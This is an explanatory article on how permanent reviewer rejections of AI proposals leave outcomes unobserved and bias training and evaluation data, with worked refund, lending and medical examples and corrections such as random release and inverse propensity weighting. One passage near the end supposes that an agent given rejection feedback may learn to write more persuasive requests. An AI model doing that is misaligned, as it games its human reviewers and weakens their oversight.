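# How irreversible reviewer actions bias the feedback that trains AI systems

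## How a reviewer's decision becomes training data

Many AI systems act only after a person has agreed. A chatbot drafts a reply, and a support worker sends it or deletes it. An AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, asks for permission before it moves money. In both cases the person is a reviewer, someone who approves, edits or rejects an AI system's output or proposed action before it takes effect. Companies record these decisions, and many use the records to train and test the next version of the system.

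Reviewers' records usually lack evidence of whether a rejection was correct. Approved items are released, and a bad approval tends to lead to a complaint or a loss. But if nobody releases a rejected item and no reviewer sees it again, the rejection is permanent, and a mistaken rejection looks exactly like a sound one in the data. Lenders, doctors, fraud analysts, content moderators and the builders of recommender systems have studied versions of this gap the longest, so much of the evidence comes from their fields and applies to AI oversight by analogy.

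### One refund, from proposal to training set

A customer tells an online shop that a pair of $180 headphones arrived faulty. The shop's AI agent reads the message and the order history and proposes a full refund with a prepaid return label. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists a refund agent among its examples. BABL AI's summary of the guide, *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, reports that it advises having agents pass high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a person. Small refunds may never reach a person. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends pausing only risky actions, because people who must review everything start to approve without looking.

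According to the documentation of LangChain, a software framework for building agents, "approve" runs the action as proposed, "edit" changes its details before it runs, and "reject" skips it and returns feedback to the agent. In the shop, if the reviewer approves the refund, the customer gets the money and returns the headphones, and a warehouse worker tests them. If the reviewer rejects it, the customer keeps the headphones and nobody tests them. An edit, like a rejection, prevents the shop from learning how the original proposal would have turned out. If the reviewer cuts the refund to $90 and lets the customer keep the headphones, the shop learns only how the customer responds to the $90.

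The decision then goes into a log. AWS advises companies to record approval decisions with timestamps and reviewers' identities for compliance. If the shop also adds a column for the warehouse's test result, that column will be blank for every rejected refund. An auditor can still use the log to see who decided what, but an engineer can't use it to find out which of the rejected refunds were justified.

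Developers then retrain the model on the logged decisions. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pipeline at Airbnb, where 40 support workers annotated more than 5,000 cases while an AI system drafted replies for them. The system offered two drafts at a time, and the worker recorded which was better and by how much, whether they adopted it and why, and which background documents were irrelevant or missing. An automated filter removed 34.5% of the examples before the team trained the reply-writing model.

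The team also used the adoption decision to filter the training data. When it trained on clearly preferred drafts, the helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score, which measures overlap between the sources the model cites and those a person cites, fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When it kept only the preferred drafts that staff had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation was 0.137. So Airbnb had a good engineering reason to drop drafts its staff turned down. But these scores reflect what people and automated judges thought of a reply, not whether it solved the customer's problem.

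Logs also serve as test sets, where the gap causes a different problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that the system is supposed to improve.

### Judgement and outcome

The judgement is what the reviewer decided. The outcome is what happened after release, or what would have happened if the shop had released the item. For the headphones, the judgement is "reject" and the outcome is whether the warehouse would have found a fault. When a reviewer rejects an item, the judgement is recorded but the outcome is never observed. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the same gap in data from child-protection hotlines, which include the screener's decision on every call but later events only for the cases the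 screener forwarded.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sorts prediction tasks by whether the decision affects the target. A label that an annotator assigns, such as the toxicity of a comment, does not depend on what anyone decides to do about the comment. Such a label may still measure the wrong thing, but the paper's four other sources of bias, including selective labels, arise only when the decision affects the target. The framework excludes generative models, so applying it to an agent's refund proposals extends it.

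Let X be the recorded features of a proposed refund, such as the price, the order history and whether the customer sent a photo. Let Y = 1 if the refund was justified and 0 otherwise. Let O = 1 if the shop released the refund and 0 otherwise.

- Exposure means that an item reached someone or took effect, so that feedback on it could exist: O = 1.
- Propensity is the probability of exposure for an item with given features: P(O = 1 | X).
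- Selective labels are data in which outcomes are known only for the cases an earlier decision let through: the log holds Y if O = 1 and a blank if O = 0.
- Outcomes are missing completely at random if release is a lottery: P(O = 1 | X, Y) = P(O = 1).
- Outcomes are missing at random if the recorded features explain which ones are missing: P(O = 1 | X, Y) = P(O = 1 | X).
- Outcomes are missing not at random if something unrecorded, or the outcome itself, also matters: P(O = 1 | X, Y) ≠ P(O = 1 | X).

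Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, apply these conditions to consumer lending. If a lender always follows one scorecard, outcomes are missing at random. They become missing not at random once a loan officer overrides the scorecard because of something outside the recorded features (in their example, a court judgment against the applicant). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the same concern about judges, who see things about a defendant that the data don't record. Human review of AI agents seems likely to produce this harder case routinely, since reviewers are there to catch what the software misses.

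A hypothetical example shows how much the resulting models can differ. Of 100 refund claims with identical recorded features, 60 are justified. The reviewers listen to the customers' phone calls, which are not in the log, and approve 45 of the justified claims and 5 of the unjustified ones.

| What the model trains on | What it learns about this kind of claim |
|---|---|
| True outcomes of all 100 claims (which nobody has) | 60% justified |
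| Reviewers' judgements | 50% approved |
| Outcomes of the 50 released claims | 90% justified |
| Outcomes, with each blank entered as "not justified" | 45% justified |

A model trained on the judgements has no missing data, but it estimates the propensity, P(O = 1 | X). It also learns the reviewers' mistakes, because 15 justified claims are labelled as bad. Another year of decisions by the same reviewers would show the same pattern.

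A model trained on the outcomes has accurate labels from an unrepresentative sample. It estimates P(Y = 1 | X, O = 1), the chance that a claim is justified given that a reviewer already believed it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is the answer to a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Bayes' rule links the two quantities:

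P(Y = 1 | X, O = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(O = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(O = 1 | X)

With the figures above, that is 0.60 × 0.75 / 0.50 = 0.90. If outcomes are missing at random, the two release probabilities on the right are equal and cancel, and the model gets the right answer, provided that some claims of that kind were released. The model's error grows as reviewers make better use of information that the log omits.

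The remedies also differ. A second reading of rejected claims can correct judgements without paying out any money. Hidden outcomes require either actual releases or an assumption to replace them. The 2018 paper takes the second approach, using the experts' decision as the label where they are very confident and observed outcomes everywhere else, which works as long as the confident experts are right.

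The labeling method in the last row of the table is common in medical research. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies models trained on data that counts patients without a test result as healthy. If doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, such a model underestimates illness in the less-tested group. A shop would make the same mistake by setting "justified" to zero by default and updating it only when headphones reach the warehouse.

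Selection can even reverse a signal. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using only emergency patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation. Among such patients the models scored 0.740 to 0.770, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Among untested patients they scored 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing. The comparison is imperfect because the untested patients had no catheterisation results, so the researchers scored the models on heart attacks, deaths and similar events within 30 days instead. The researchers' explanation is that a patient with a normal-looking ECG gets the invasive test only if something else alarmed the doctor, so a normal ECG goes with disease more often among tested patients than among patients in general. By analogy, a refund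 claim with no photo gets through only if the phone call was convincing, so a model trained on released refunds could come to treat a missing photo as a sign of honesty.

Testing a model only on released cases gives misleading results even when outcomes are missing at random. Kozodoi and colleagues note that a test set of accepted borrowers contains the applicants the lender thought safest, so results on it overstate how well a scorecard will perform on all applicants.

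Several fields ran into this problem separately and gave it different names. In medicine it is called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose level of PSA, a blood marker, exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, which leaves little information about cancer in men below it. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983, and Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, are still refining methods that assume the results are missing at random. In economics, Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, the working paper behind his 1979 article, considered wages, which researchers observe only for people who work. He showed that the selection acts like a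 variable left out of the regression. An analyst can estimate that variable from each person's probability of inclusion and add it back, given assumptions about how the errors are distributed. In lending, estimating how declined applicants would have repaid is called reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses 9,780 credit applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted, and the other 5,780 have no repayment record. The name "selective labels" comes from Lakkaraju and co-authors, whose *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) took bail as its main example, where a court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

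### How a rejection becomes irreversible

An "irreversible" rejection can mean that nobody ever releases the item, that nobody looks at it again, or that the model stops producing anything like it. Each of these destroys different information.

If a reviewer never releases a held case, no one can observe what release would have led to. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the record cannot contain the event that a risk score is meant to predict. Late release can also lose information. A shop that pays the headphones refund four months late will learn something, but by then the customer may have thrown the headphones away or left for a competitor.

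Without a second review, the first reviewer's judgement goes unchecked. In a second review, another reviewer examines the rejected item without releasing it. A colleague who listened to the same phone calls might recognise some of the 15 justified claims in the example, and comparing the two reviewers' decisions would at least show how often they disagree. The second decision would still be a judgement, though, and both reviewers can make the same mistake. A permanent rejection prevents both release and second review.

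A hold, or quarantine, stops the refund from going out but keeps the proposal intact, with everything needed to carry it out later, until someone releases it or a deadline passes. Agent software already has most of what this requires. LangChain's *human in the loop* documentation describes an interrupt that halts the agent and saves its state, so that work can resume after a person decides. But this pause comes before the decision, and a rejection still skips the action. To make rejections reversible, a shop would have to keep the saved state after the reviewer says no.

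A reviewer's decision can affect more than the item reviewed, because developers can use it in training. They can pair rejected drafts with accepted ones to push a model towards the accepted kind. They can also train a reward model, which learns from human feedback to score outputs, and use its scores to guide another model's training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many copies of a model, carry forward those whose actions earned a reward and drop the rest. The paper summarises such procedures by how often each action earns a reward in each situation. That frequency leaves out who judged the action and by what criteria, so a careless reviewer's rejections count as much as a careful one's.

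A manager can reopen a rejected refund, but if the agent has stopped proposing refunds for claims without a photo, there is no proposal to reopen and no row in the log. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, describe a fully automated version of this loop, in which a program replaces the reviewer. A predictor scores each candidate action, a model that uses more compute carries out only those above a threshold, and the results update the predictor. Actions below the threshold have a propensity of exactly zero, so the predictor never receives a result that could correct a mistaken low score. The system is in a state of censoring when this happens to a whole kind of item in every round.

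## What theory and simulation show about repeated rejection

Wrong approvals tend to come to light but wrong rejections seldom do, so the log of a single round lacks evidence of most wrong rejections. When developers use the log to decide what the system proposes next, this gap affects later rounds too, because they get new evidence to correct estimates that were too favourable but none to correct those that were too harsh. Researchers have studied this process in models simple enough to solve on paper and in simulations that generate the outcomes of rejected cases, which lets them compare the estimates with the true answer. Almost all of this work concerns automatic rules rather than human reviewers, so it applies to AI oversight by analogy.

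### One bad sample

Suppose an AI system produces 100 kinds of output, and each kind is good 60% of the time. The developer, who doesn't know this, releases one sample of each kind and looks at the outcome. After a bad outcome the developer drops the kind for good. After a good one, the developer releases one more sample. These are the expected results:

| What happened | Kinds | Samples | Good samples | Average per kind |
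|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample bad, kind dropped | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| First sample good, second bad | 24 | 48 | 24 | 0.5 |
| Both samples good | 36 | 72 | 72 | 1 |
| All kinds | 100 | 160 | 96 | 0.48 |

Averaging the samples within each kind, and then averaging those 100 figures, gives 0.48, while pooling all the samples gives 96/160 = 0.60, the true rate. Pooling works here because the developer decides to take a second sample before knowing how it will turn out, so every sample taken has a 60% chance of being good. Averaging by kind comes out too low because it gives a kind with one bad sample as much weight as a kind with two good ones.

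The pooled figure doesn't help much in deciding which kinds to keep, since it is one number for all of them. It is also right only because the kinds are equally good. If half of them were good 80% of the time and half 40%, the better kinds would get more second samples, and the pooled figure would be 0.625, above the true average of 0.60. To choose between kinds, the developer needs the average for each kind, and 40 of those averages are zero, each based on one sample, even though the 40 dropped kinds are exactly as good as the other 60.

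Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argue that an organisation that repeats whatever has succeeded abandons risky and novel options after early bad luck, so it comes to look cautious and set in its ways even if nobody in it dislikes risk. They named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold stoves as well. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias, but it also means staying longer with options that really are bad.

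Rejection can bias a learner's estimates even when it isn't permanent. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then ten more times if those results average above zero, but only once more if they average below. Ten more samples dilute an early average of +1 to an expected final average of 2/12, or about 0.17, while one more sample brings an early average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. High and low early averages are equally common, so the final average is 0.141 too low in expectation, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero.

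Denrell's formula for the expected error is

−σ√k(h − l) / [√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)]

where k is the number of early samples, h the number of further samples after a high start, l the number after a low start, and σ the standard deviation of the payoffs. Noisier results increase the error in proportion. Permanent rejection corresponds to l = 0, which would take the error in this example from −0.141 to −0.235. So one further look at each option with a poor start removes 40% of the bias that permanent rejection would cause.

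Better statistical methods help only partly. A Bayesian learner who starts from a correct prior belief and weights results by how much evidence they provide is right on average across many options. But Denrell proves that, when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, more than half of such learners still end up with an estimate below the prior average. The average stays correct because a minority of learners overestimate by a larger amount.

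In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove a general result for procedures that choose repeatedly among several options, such as adaptive clinical trials and online A/B tests. The result holds if a better record never reduces an option's chance of being sampled again and if, when the procedure passes over an option, that option's past results don't affect which of the others it picks. The expected sample average of every option, including the best one, is then at or below its true value. It equals the true value only if the number of samples doesn't depend on that option's own results.

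Their simplest case has two options with success rates μ₁ and μ₂. An analyst samples each option once, then takes a third sample from whichever did better, with ties going to option 1. The expected error in option 1's average is −½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂. If μ₁ = 0.6 and option 2 always succeeds (μ₂ = 1), the error is −0.12, so option 1's expected average is 0.48 instead of 0.60.

Nie and colleagues also simulated three options over 500 rounds. A method that always picked the option with the highest average could keep picking an inferior one, and the bias against the best option then never faded. A method that gave a bonus to options with few samples soon brought the best option's bias to zero, though it left the others underestimated. Picking an option at random some of the time doesn't remove the bias from the averages, but it supplies data for correcting them. A dashboard that ranks an AI agent's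 types of action by past success rate would have the same bias if the company uses a type less often after poor early results.

### Apple tasting

Computer scientists call learning from one-sided feedback "apple tasting", a name from *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992). A learner meets apples one at a time and either tastes or throws away each one. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out what an apple was like only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filtering as an example. Users notice spam that reaches the inbox, but they seldom check the spam folder for real mail.

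Two examples from Raman and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry. In the first, exactly one of an unlimited number of apple varieties is rotten. A learner that tastes everything makes one mistake and avoids that variety afterward. In the second, exactly one variety is good. With full feedback, a learner that starts by throwing everything away would also make only one mistake, because it would learn that it had discarded a good apple. Under apple tasting, it gets no feedback on discarded apples, so it has to keep tasting rotten ones in search of the good variety or risk discarding that variety every time it appears. In the worst case, its expected number of mistakes grows with √T, where T is the number of apples.

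Helmbold and his co-authors found a general limit on this cost. Take a method that, with full feedback, would wrongly accept at most M₊ items and wrongly reject at most M₋. They showed how to convert it into a randomised apple-tasting method whose expected number of mistakes is at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The square root comes from a trade-off between tasting rotten apples and discarding good ones. Suppose that whenever the learner would discard an apple, it instead tastes it with probability p. It then tastes up to pT rotten apples, and it discards on average about 1/p good apples before it catches each of its M₋ errors. The total, pT + M₋/p, is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T × M₋).

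For 10,000 apples and ten errors of each type, a learner with full feedback would make at most 20 mistakes. If it gets feedback only on the apples it tastes, the limit is about 642, and it has to taste about 3% of the apples it would rather discard. With a million apples, the limit rises to about 6,335 but falls from 6.4% to 0.6% of decisions, as long as the learner keeps tasting. If it stops, it can repeat the same wrong rejection for as long as that kind of apple keeps arriving.

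These figures assume that some rule available to the learner classifies every apple correctly. Raman and colleagues extended the analysis to noisy labels, where no rule is perfect. In that setting, the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best fixed rule still grows only slightly faster than √T.

For a long time, nearly all the known methods relied on randomness. Chase and Mehalel (2024) proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that when labels are free of noise, a deterministic learner can learn whatever a randomised one can. With noisy labels, deterministic learners can do much worse. Refund and loan outcomes are noisy because two cases with the same recorded features can turn out differently.

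*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) extends the model by letting the learner choose which item to examine next. When the learner predicts a rejection, it records a star in its history, just as the shop's log has a blank for every rejected refund.

### Retraining on accepted cases

A more familiar procedure than apple tasting is to fit a model to the accepted cases, accept new cases that score above a threshold, and refit the model with their outcomes included. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, show how this can go wrong even with unlimited data.

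In the model of Kilbertus and colleagues, a lender gains 1 − c from a loan that the borrower repays, loses c on a default, and gains nothing from a rejection. The best rule is to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is at least c. Suppose that c is 0.5, that the lender rejects everyone without a credit history, and that 70% of those people would in fact repay. The log contains no outcomes for them, so when the lender tests a new rule on the log, the measured profit is the same whether the rule accepts or rejects them. Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that if the starting rule rejects a group worth accepting, at least one of the rules that score highest on the observed data keeps rejecting that group and earns less than the best possible rule. This is true however much data the lender collects under the starting rule.

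The lender has no hidden information in this model, so its outcomes are missing at random. But its decisions violate positivity, the condition that every kind of item has a propensity above zero. A deterministic apple taster can succeed because it plans its tastings, which a lender using a fixed threshold does not do.

Because of the tie, a fitted model has to extrapolate from the people the lender accepted to the people it turned away. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove how wrong that extrapolation can be. They study performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the population because people respond to it. Earlier research showed that repeated retraining on complete data can, under certain conditions, settle on a stable model, one that best fits the population it brings about. Proposition 3.1 compares retraining on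 everyone with retraining on accepted cases alone, and its proof uses a population that never changes.

Each applicant has one feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. All of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and a maximum B. It gives each applicant a score of θx and converts that score into a repayment probability, σ(θx) = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). The lender accepts everyone whose score is at least zero.

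If the lender could train on all applicants, it would choose θ to minimise the average loss

0.9 ln(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this curve is σ(θ) − 0.1. σ(θ) is at least 0.5 for every permitted θ, so the slope is always positive and the best choice is θ = 0. Everyone then scores zero and the lender accepts everyone, which is the right decision.

Now suppose the lender starts with any θ above zero and trains only on the people it accepts. It rejects every applicant with x = −1, because their scores are negative. The accepted applicants all have x = 1 and all repay. On their data the loss is ln(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining pushes θ up to B. In the next round the lender rejects the same 90% of applicants, and retraining gives B again. If B is 5, the model estimates the rejected applicants' chance of repaying at 0.7%, when it is actually 100%. The two solutions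 are B apart, the full width of the permitted range, and B can be any size.

The example is deliberately extreme. Its model has one coefficient and no constant term, so it can't raise its estimate for one group without lowering it for the other. A more flexible model might avoid this problem. The proposition shows that the retraining procedure places no limit on the size of the error, but it doesn't show how large the error typically is.

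Valdrighi and colleagues propose to train on the rejected cases too, using a range of possible outcomes for each. Let α(x) be the true probability that a case with features x is good, and suppose the developer knows that it lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Write Δ for the loss if the case is good minus the loss if it is bad. The expected loss is then

(loss if bad) + α(x)Δ

This is a straight line in α(x), so its highest value lies at one of the two limits. The worst-case loss is a smooth curve just above that value, which makes it easier to minimise:

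(loss if bad) + ln(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

Accepted cases keep their ordinary loss because the developer knows their outcomes. For a hypothetical rejected claim with a 20% to 60% chance of being justified, the worst-case loss is 1.77 for a prediction of 10% and 1.37 for a prediction of 40%. Training therefore moves the model away from rejecting claims more confidently than the evidence supports.

The gap between this model and one trained on complete data has an upper bound. For a logistic model, after one round of retraining, the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

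(R/γ) × E[(1 − O)(u − l)]

where R is the largest size a case's features can have, γ measures how sharply the loss curves, and O is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a rejected one. If the developer rejects 40% of cases and the limits are 0.5 apart on average, the expectation is 0.2. Rejecting fewer cases or narrowing the limits reduces it. Over many rounds the distance from the stable model stays below κ/(1 − η) in the long run, where κ is the largest one-round gap and η is a number below 1 that rises with how strongly the population reacts. Valdrighi and colleagues do not prove that the model ever settles down, only that it stays within this distance.

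A developer with no other knowledge has to set the method's limits at 0 and 1. Valdrighi and colleagues narrow them by assuming that similar cases have similar chances, with a constant L that caps how fast the chance can change as the features change. If accepted claims with certain features are justified 70% of the time and L is 0.15, then a rejected claim two units away has a chance of at least 40%. But accepted cases alone can't reveal L, because the same accepted cases are compatible with different chances for the rejected ones. Someone has to supply L from knowledge of the field or release some rejected cases to estimate it.

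Their lending simulation uses a population based on American credit scores. In each of 400 rounds, the lender sees 100,000 applicants, accepts those with a predicted repayment chance of at least 50%, and retrains. Applicants' credit scores then rise or fall depending on the model's prediction and their true chance of repaying. The training objective also penalises differences in average score between Black and white applicants. The researchers compare each method with an oracle, a model that receives everyone's outcomes.

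With the correct L, the worst-case method ended at a distance of 0.212 from the oracle's solution, closer than any other method, and performed almost as well as the oracle. Training on accepted cases alone performed poorly. Adding accepted cases from earlier rounds barely helped, presumably because the same sort of applicant was missing from all of them. A method that reweights cases by their propensity diverged, and the researchers suggest that the fixed threshold violated its assumptions.

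A large distance between parameters doesn't always mean much worse decisions. Estimating L from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants gave 0.287 instead of the true 0.15. This error raised the distance to 0.363 but increased the loss by only 0.001. The pseudo-label method of Chang and Wiens fills in missing outcomes with the model's own estimates. When applicants' scores reacted more strongly to decisions, it also matched the oracle's performance, although its parameters ended up farther away.

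### Censoring that standard tests miss

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) studies censoring, in which every retrained model keeps rejecting the same kind of case. Its main example is Americans with no credit history, about 26 million people by the paper's count, who can't get a loan and so can't build a history. Censoring isn't always a mistake, since some of these people would have defaulted, but the lender can't find out which ones.

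To show how hard censoring is to detect, Chien and colleagues measure each model's AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen good case higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A developer can calculate only the observed AUC, which uses cases with known outcomes. In a simulation, the researchers can also calculate the true AUC, which uses an unbiased sample of everyone.

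They describe four causes of censoring and give an example of each. The figures in brackets are for the same system without the problem.

| Cause | What went wrong | Observed AUC | True AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample selection bias | The starting data had no good cases from one group | 0.811 (0.795) | 0.660 (0.756) |
| Operational change | The lender changed its approval threshold once, at the start | 0.790 (0.774) | 0.638 (0.756) |
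| Distribution shift | One of the group's features had different values in the starting data | 0.787 (0.756) | 0.614 (0.756) |
| Uneven data quality | Many good cases in one group had the wrong label | 0.500 (0.500) | 0.738 (0.826) |

In the first three rows the damaged system looked slightly better than the healthy one. A developer who compared observed AUCs would have picked the wrong model each time. (The last row comes from a toy example that gives every accepted case the same prediction, so the observed AUC is 0.5 whatever happens.)

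The label-noise example may be the closest to human review. In one subgroup, 70 of 100 cases are good, but 40% of the good ones are mislabelled, so only 42 are marked as good. A model that follows the majority label rejects the whole subgroup, and then no new outcomes arrive to correct the labels. By analogy, if most proposals of some kind are good but reviewers wrongly reject 40% of the good ones, a model trained on their judgements could stop making such proposals.

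Chien and colleagues then simulated eight lenders for 12 rounds each. They created the censoring by deleting every good case in one group from the starting data. Retraining hardly helped. Lenders with no safeguard approved between 0% and 2.7% of the censored group, compared with 33.5% to 65.5% for lenders that started with representative data. The observed AUC was higher than the true AUC in all eight simulations.

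They tested two safeguards. Randomization means approving 1% of the applicants whom the model would reject, chosen either evenly or with more weight on the lowest predicted chances. Recourse means telling rejected applicants what to change in order to qualify and letting them apply again. In a simulation where every feature really did affect repayment, the results were:

| Safeguard | True AUC | Share of the censored group approved |
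|---|---|---|
| None | 0.671 | 0.0% |
| Random approval, even | 0.738 | 14.6% |
| Random approval, weighted | 0.744 | 21.3% |
| Recourse | 0.727 | 41.6% |
| Recourse and even random approval | 0.738 | 53.0% |
| No censoring to begin with | 0.777 | 58.6% |

A small amount of random approval recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. Weighting it towards the lowest predictions was risky. In two of the other simulations, the weighted version approved only 1.2% of the group, while unweighted random approval reached about 12%. Random approval is also slow to reach small groups. If a group makes up 1% of rejections and the lender approves 1% of rejections at random, it will see one member of the group for every 10,000 rejections, and one outcome won't change the model. Some people also object to random approval on ethical grounds.

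Recourse brought in more people, partly because the simulation assumes that every rejected applicant follows the advice. It works well when following the advice also makes repayment more likely. When the changes raised applicants' scores without making repayment more likely, the true AUC was 0.707 with recourse, lower than the 0.763 with even random approval. In another simulation, the recommended changes made applicants' outcomes worse on balance, and the AUC didn't improve. Recourse also fails if the required change is larger than anyone can make.

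In AI oversight, the closest equivalent of recourse is a rejection with feedback, which lets the agent revise and resubmit its proposal. If the reviewer asks for evidence of whether a refund is justified, such as a photo of the fault, the second proposal should be better. But if the reviewer objects only to the wording, the agent may just learn to write more persuasive requests.

Simulations like these show that a loop can shut a group out and that a standard metric can fail to detect it. They can't show how often this happens in deployed systems, where the group could be any combination of features and nobody has the true outcomes. The simulated lenders also apply one threshold to everyone, whereas human reviewers disagree, so a proposal that one reviewer always rejects may get past another. Complete censoring is therefore probably rarer under human review, at least until developers train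 a model or filter on the reviewers' decisions and apply it to every proposal before a person sees it.

### Simulated recommender loops

Recommender systems have a weaker form of the same feedback loop. Users can react only to items the system shows them, and developers retrain the system on those reactions. A low-scoring item is usually shown less often rather than removed, just as the learner in Denrell's example takes fewer samples after a poor start. In an early simulation from 2018, Chaney and co-authors found that training on such data made users' behaviour more alike without making the recommendations more useful to them.

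Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, reviewed attempts to correct these loops. They screened 347 papers and kept the 24 that tested a correction over repeated retraining, in a simulation or on live users. All but two of the 24 concern recommender systems, and 17 have at least one author from industry.

Few studies test corrections over repeated retraining. Stoecker and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their corrections on a fixed dataset without updating the model. This is a serious weakness because simulations with many rounds of retraining have found corrections that work at first and fail later. A fixed dataset can also hide the bias from evaluators. If developers add users' reactions to the training data, the model becomes more biased, and if they add them to the test data, the test becomes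 biased in the same direction.

The 24 studies don't together provide an estimate of the effect's size, because they were designed to test remedies, mostly in their own simulators, and used different measures. Just over half reported only performance, and fewer than a third reported both performance and fairness. Click-through rate, the share of displayed items that users click on, was among the most common measures of performance. Like the observed AUC, it excludes items the system never showed, so a recommender can hide good items without lowering its click-through rate.

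## What reweighting and exploration can correct

Because recommender systems get no feedback on items that users never saw, film ratings come mostly from people who expected to like the film. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, show how badly this can mislead a developer. They filled in every missing rating in a small film dataset to get a complete set, then hid 95% of the ratings, low ones most often. They compared two sets of predictions. Set A gave five stars to some one-star films, and set B made the same mistake equally often on four-star films. Across all ratings, A was wrong by 0.102 stars on average and B by 0.026. On the visible ratings, A's error was 0.011 and B's was 0.173. A standard test would have picked A, the worse set, because most of its mistakes were on one-star films, whose ratings were nearly all hidden.

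The usual correction is inverse propensity scoring (IPS), which counts each observed case 1/p times, where p is its propensity. A rating with a 10% chance of being visible counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar ratings that stayed hidden. In the film experiment, the IPS estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, the same as the true errors.

### Why the weights work

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of an AI system's n outputs are fine. Let Yᵢ = 1 if output i is fine and 0 if not, let Oᵢ = 1 if someone released it and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be its propensity. The IPS estimate is

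(1/n) Σ OᵢYᵢ/pᵢ

Rejected outputs contribute nothing to the sum, so the developer can calculate it without knowing their outcomes. On average Oᵢ equals pᵢ, so the expected value of the estimate is

(1/n) Σ E[Oᵢ]Yᵢ/pᵢ = (1/n) Σ pᵢYᵢ/pᵢ
= (1/n) Σ Yᵢ

which is the true share. The propensities cancel whatever the pattern of good and bad outputs, provided that every pᵢ is correct and above zero. The same argument covers training. If the developer multiplies each released case's loss by 1/pᵢ, the expected total equals the loss on complete data.

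In an example with 1,000 outputs, reviewers approve 800, of which 700 turn out to be fine. They reject the other 200, but a lottery releases each rejected output with a probability of 10%. It releases 20, and 8 of those are fine.

| Reviewers' decision | Outputs | Propensity | Released | Fine | Weight | Estimated total fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 800 | 1 | 800 | 700 | 1 | 700 |
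| Reject | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | | 820 | 708 | | 780 |

Of the 820 released outputs, 708 are fine, which gives an estimate of 86% for all outputs. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) lowers that estimate to 78% and implies that about 80 of the 200 rejections were mistakes.

### Reducing the noise

The estimate of 78% depends heavily on 20 outputs. One more good output among them would have raised it by a full percentage point. If each output has its own lottery, the variance of the IPS estimate is

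(1/n²) Σ Yᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ

Approved outputs add nothing to this sum because their propensity is 1. The estimated 80 good outputs among the rejections add 0.9/0.1 = 9 each, for a total of 720. The square root of 720 is about 27, so the standard error is about 27 outputs in 1,000, or 2.7 points. This treats the 1,000 outputs as fixed and counts only the randomness of the lottery. With a release chance of 1%, the standard error would be 8.9 points, and *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) notes that the error has no upper limit as propensities approach zero.

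A common remedy is clipping, which replaces any weight above a limit M with M:

(1/n) Σ OᵢYᵢ min(1/pᵢ, M)

Clipping the weights at M = 5 makes the 8 good releases count for 40 outputs instead of 80. The standard error halves to 1.3 points, but the estimate falls to 74%, so clipping does more harm than good here. It helps more when a few cases with tiny propensities cause most of the noise. For an outcome that is never negative, clipping can only lower the estimate, so it undercounts wrong rejections.

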